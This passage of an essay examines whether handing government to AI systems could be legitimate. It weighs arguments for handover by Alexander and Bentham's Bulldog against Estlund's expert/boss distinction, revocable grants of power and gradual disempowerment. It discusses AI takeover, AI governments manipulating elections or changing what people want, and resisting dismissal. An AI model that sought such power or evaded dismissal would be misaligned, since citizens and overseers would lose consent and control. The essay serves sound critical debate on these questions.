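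Alexander also argues that keeping humans in charge will become more dangerous. A would-be tyrant today needs workers and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate. Once AI can do both jobs, whoever commands the AI army could seize power permanently. Even if the president, the speaker of the legislature and the military chiefs all had to approve every order, they could still seize power by conspiring. He proposes making the AI soldiers loyal to democracy itself instead of to any person. He accepts that this is already a form of handover, because the government would ultimately depend on what the AIs valued.

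Alexander then asks readers to imagine a constitutional amendment that lets an AI run for president. The candidate is cleverer than its four human rivals, cannot lie, wants nothing for itself, and has policies closer to the reader's own than any rival's. He thinks we should mourn the people better politicians would have saved. Suppose bad policy causes 20,000 avoidable deaths a year in some country, and an AI government would prevent half of them. Keeping human politicians for another ten years would then result in 100,000 deaths that the AI government would have prevented.

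In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues for handing power to AIs because they could be more virtuous than people, better informed, and fast enough to handle crises that leave humans no time to think. They might also avoid the kind of moral errors that nearly every past society made. Bentham's Bulldog says people should first check that the AIs have no hidden motives, reason well about ethics, hold stable preferences, and have already managed something smaller, such as a company. Under this proposal, humans could keep the solar system while AIs decided what to do with the rest of the universe.

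The writer Teslo doubts that anyone could establish that an AI was benevolent enough. In *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), she also asks what role the consent of most of humanity would play. Bentham's Bulldog responds to the doubt about benevolence by saying that people should wait, because in 500 years they will either know whether the AIs are safe or be dead. That is a fair answer to someone who thinks handover must always be wrong, but it doesn't help a government that has to decide sooner.

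The comparison with rubbish collection also leaves out a state's distinctive power to make everyone pay for it, including people who think it does harm, whereas customers can usually cancel a service. Redistribution takes money from some people to give to others, and they may disagree about what would count as doing it better.

Bentham's Bulldog answers the concern about lost voting rights by arguing that if digital minds eventually vastly outnumber people, and AIs are more likely than humans to look after them, handover would benefit billions of beings for each human who lost a say. This is the reasoning of a planner that maximises total welfare, and people who reject it for homes and friends have no reason to accept it for governments. Bentham's Bulldog also proposes a more liberal route, in which digital minds receive political rights and come to make most decisions because there are so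 many of them. But digital minds can be copied, so in a country of 50 million human voters, anyone who could pay to run 51 million copies of one mind would win every election.

Mowshowitz supports handover only because he has seen no better plan for a world with superintelligence. He thinks the suggested alternatives are either worse or would soon collapse, and that the only other option is not to build superintelligence. This is a serious challenge to Altman and Wang, who reject handover while their companies build more capable systems. Even if he is right, an AI ruler isn't legitimate just because people cannot avoid it.

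### Expertise and authority

The philosopher David Estlund addressed the general problem in *Democratic Authority* (2008), though he wasn't writing about AI. He grants that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better which ones those are, but he denies that this knowledge entitles them to rule. His answer to someone who infers authority from expertise is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He calls this inference the expert/boss fallacy.

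Suppose a woman can judge guilt more accurately than any jury. If she correctly identifies a burglar and locks him in her cellar, she has still kidnapped him. A court may imprison him after a fair trial, even though courts make more mistakes than she does. Her skill would be a good reason to call her as a witness or make her a judge, but somebody with authority would have to appoint her.

Estlund fills the gap between expertise and authority by proposing that nobody may rule others without a justification that is acceptable from every reasonable point of view. Proposals to give power to the wise fail this test because people can reasonably disagree about who the wise are. For instance, if educated citizens had extra votes, others could suspect that educated people also tended to have some bias that outweighed the benefit of their knowledge. Their objection would be reasonable even if they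 couldn't identify the bias.

The quality of decisions still matters in this theory. Estlund thinks democracy has authority partly because it tends to decide better than chance would. A coin toss is also fair, but few people would accept one as a way to choose a health policy.

Estlund also describes a case that could help someone who defends handing government to an AI. After a plane crash, a flight attendant orders an uninjured passenger to help the wounded, and the passenger refuses to accept her authority. Estlund holds that it is wrong to refuse her authority, and that the passenger is therefore under it anyway. If an AI could prevent 10,000 deaths a year, perhaps people who refused to let it govern would be like this passenger.

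The comparison works best in an emergency with an obvious aim. Everyone on the plane can see that the wounded need help, and the attendant's authority ends when the ambulances arrive. A government also decides how to weigh liberty against safety, or the old against the young, and reasonable people could doubt that an AI had learned to weigh these correctly, particularly if a private company had trained it. These doubts might shrink after decades of open testing by people with opposed politics. So Estlund's argument shows that an AI's supporters need more than proof of its competence, but not that they could never succeed.

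Amodei's "never" is a stronger claim. Democracies already let unelected judges and central bankers make some decisions, partly because they expect better results. Voters still govern themselves, because legislatures wrote these officials' mandates and can change them. An AI that set interest rates under the same conditions would be hard to condemn on legitimacy alone.

### Thinking an AI wiser and letting it decide

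Surveys suggest that many people separate competence from authority, much as Estlund does. In Global Dialogues, an international survey series run by the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project, about 37% of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. In a 2026 Rutgers-led survey of Americans, fewer than one in ten would let AI make final decisions without human supervision on matters such as loans and parole.

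Both results can be true because the surveys asked different questions. Global Dialogues asked whether AI *could* make better decisions than people's own representatives, so someone might agree because they think AI is capable or because they think badly of politicians. The Rutgers-led survey asked who should have the last word. A person who trusts an AI's judgement of parole cases may still want a human to hear an appeal.

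The samples and the decisions also differ, so we can't subtract one figure from the other. But if the same 100 people had answered both questions in these proportions, at least 28 would have thought AI could outperform their representatives and still denied it the final say on loans and parole. Those views are consistent, just as patients can trust a doctor's knowledge and still decide for themselves whether to have surgery.

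Reluctance to give AI the final say may partly reflect the control premium, the money people gave up in experiments to make a decision themselves. But the survey also asked about decisions that affect other people, such as parole. Most respondents will never face a parole board, so their answers about parole probably depend more on what they think prisoners are owed, or how much they trust the software, than on a wish for control.

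The people best placed to bring about a handover may also be unusually willing to accept one. Williams cites Teslo's estimate that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community supports handover, with a higher share inside AI companies, but this is one observer's impression, not a poll.

### Can voters give up the power to change their minds?

Alexander's AI candidate at least asks voters for permission. If they amended the constitution and elected it for four years, citizens who voted against it would be in much the same position as voters on the losing side of any other election. That would not be true if the election made the AI's rule permanent.

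Mill argued that a person's freedom does not include selling himself into slavery, because he would give up the very thing that justified letting him choose. People who vote for a permanent ruler give up other people's freedom as well as their own. If 60% vote for permanent rule by an AI, the other 40% are ruled by it despite having refused, and after about a century almost everyone living under it will have had no vote on it.

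Voters already bind later voters to some extent. Germany's constitution, for example, forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy. But that rule limits majorities so that later ones can still choose a government, while permanent AI rule would take that choice away.

The obvious solution is a grant of power that people can revoke. Bentham's Bulldog lists "no lock-in" among the conditions for handover, but uses the term to mean that the AIs must be willing to revise their own values. People would also need to be able to dismiss an AI that was unwilling to do so.

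An expiry date is not enough to give them that power. In March 1933 the German parliament gave Hitler's cabinet the power to make laws for four years. The vote was far from free, as the police had arrested many Communist members and stormtroopers were threatening other members. By the time the act was due to expire, Hitler's party had banned all the others, and parliament renewed the act.

To dismiss an AI government, voters would need reliable information that the AI did not control, an election it could not manipulate, and soldiers who would enforce the result. If the soldiers were AIs loyal to democracy, enforcement would depend on how well their designers had defined democracy. The AI government might also have changed what people want during its term, which would make re-election as weak a sign of consent as the planner's 800 approvals.

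Somebody would also have to be able to take over from the AI. *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* says AIs are likely enough to hand decisions back that people should keep their own institutions. One reader replied that institutions can formally survive while the people in them forget how to govern. Officials who only review an AI's proposals get no practice drafting their own, and in time they get worse at reviewing too. The better the AI performs, the less anyone will notice this decline, and the more wasteful it will seem to keep training people to replace it.

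A government could slow this decline by making officials run some departments without AI for part of every term. But if the AI prevents 10,000 deaths a year and officials run a tenth of the government without it, about 1,000 more people might die each year to keep the option of dismissing it. Supporters of a revocable grant have to argue that the option is worth these deaths, as insurance against an AI that goes wrong or because people are entitled to that option.

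If all these safeguards worked, a revocable grant would remove much of the objection to handing one country's government to an AI. The outvoted would be no worse off than under an elected human government, and their children could reverse the decision. But the grant would not authorise the AI to govern people in other countries, even though a superintelligence that managed one country's army and economy might affect them greatly.

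### Losing influence without deciding to

A handover may happen without anyone proposing it, so people may never get to vote on it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could permanently remove human influence over society even if no AI tries to seize power.

They argue that institutions serve people partly because voting and consumer choice give people some direct control. People also have indirect influence, because economies need workers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to create and share things. A government that neglects its citizens therefore weakens itself. As AI replaces people in these roles, institutions lose this reason to look after them.

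Suppose a state raises 80% of its revenue from people's wages. If a tenth of workers go on strike, it loses about 8% of its revenue. If it raises only 10% from wages and most of the rest from AI companies, the same strike costs it about 1%. Everyone can still vote, but the government has much less to lose by ignoring what they want between elections.

Competition makes the process hard to stop. In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, Dean Ball, the company's head of strategic futures, describes a firm whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than people can. Its managers would have a strong incentive to stop interfering, because they would only slow the firm down. Kulveit and colleagues expect organisations that resist to lose out to those that don't. They also expect each change to encourage others, as when companies that profit from replacing workers use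 the money to influence elections and public opinion.

Many of the people involved would have agreed to individual changes, such as customers choosing cheaper products and shareholders approving new software. But someone who buys cheaper insurance has not agreed to a state that no longer needs taxpayers. Nobody would have been asked about the overall result, so it could lack permission even if every transaction was voluntary.

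Ball allows that people might benefit enormously from being ruled by machines that cared about them, but he opposes it anyway. He told an audience at Harvard that humanity's history of building civilisation justifies its continued control. *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, in the student magazine The Harvard Salient, replies that Ball does not explain what makes human rule valuable. It also reports that he would consider restricting knowledge of AI to a trusted few, or nationalising the industry. Either measure might preserve human control but could concentrate it in very few people, the danger that led Alexander to favour AI soldiers.

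Bentham's Bulldog questions whether people should resist gradual disempowerment at all. Each generation eventually hands society to the next without a formal decision, and few people regard this as theft. On this view, people should worry about which AIs gain influence, since AIs that only maximise profit would be much worse than ones that care about ethics. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because parents hand society to people they raised, who will grow old and be replaced in turn.

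Human influence may also be harder to lose than Kulveit and colleagues suggest. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. Norway stayed a democracy after it became rich from oil, but it already had strong institutions, and many other oil states have remained autocracies. These examples suggest votes can protect people whose labour a state doesn't need, at least where strong institutions already exist.

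People could make some of the gradual change deliberate by requiring a vote before an AI takes over particular powers, such as setting taxes or commanding troops. A country that did this alone might fall behind its rivals, so several would probably have to agree to do it together. *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* suggests that AIs may prove better than humans at negotiating agreements to slow down. Governments might then have to rely on AI to negotiate the limits on its own authority.
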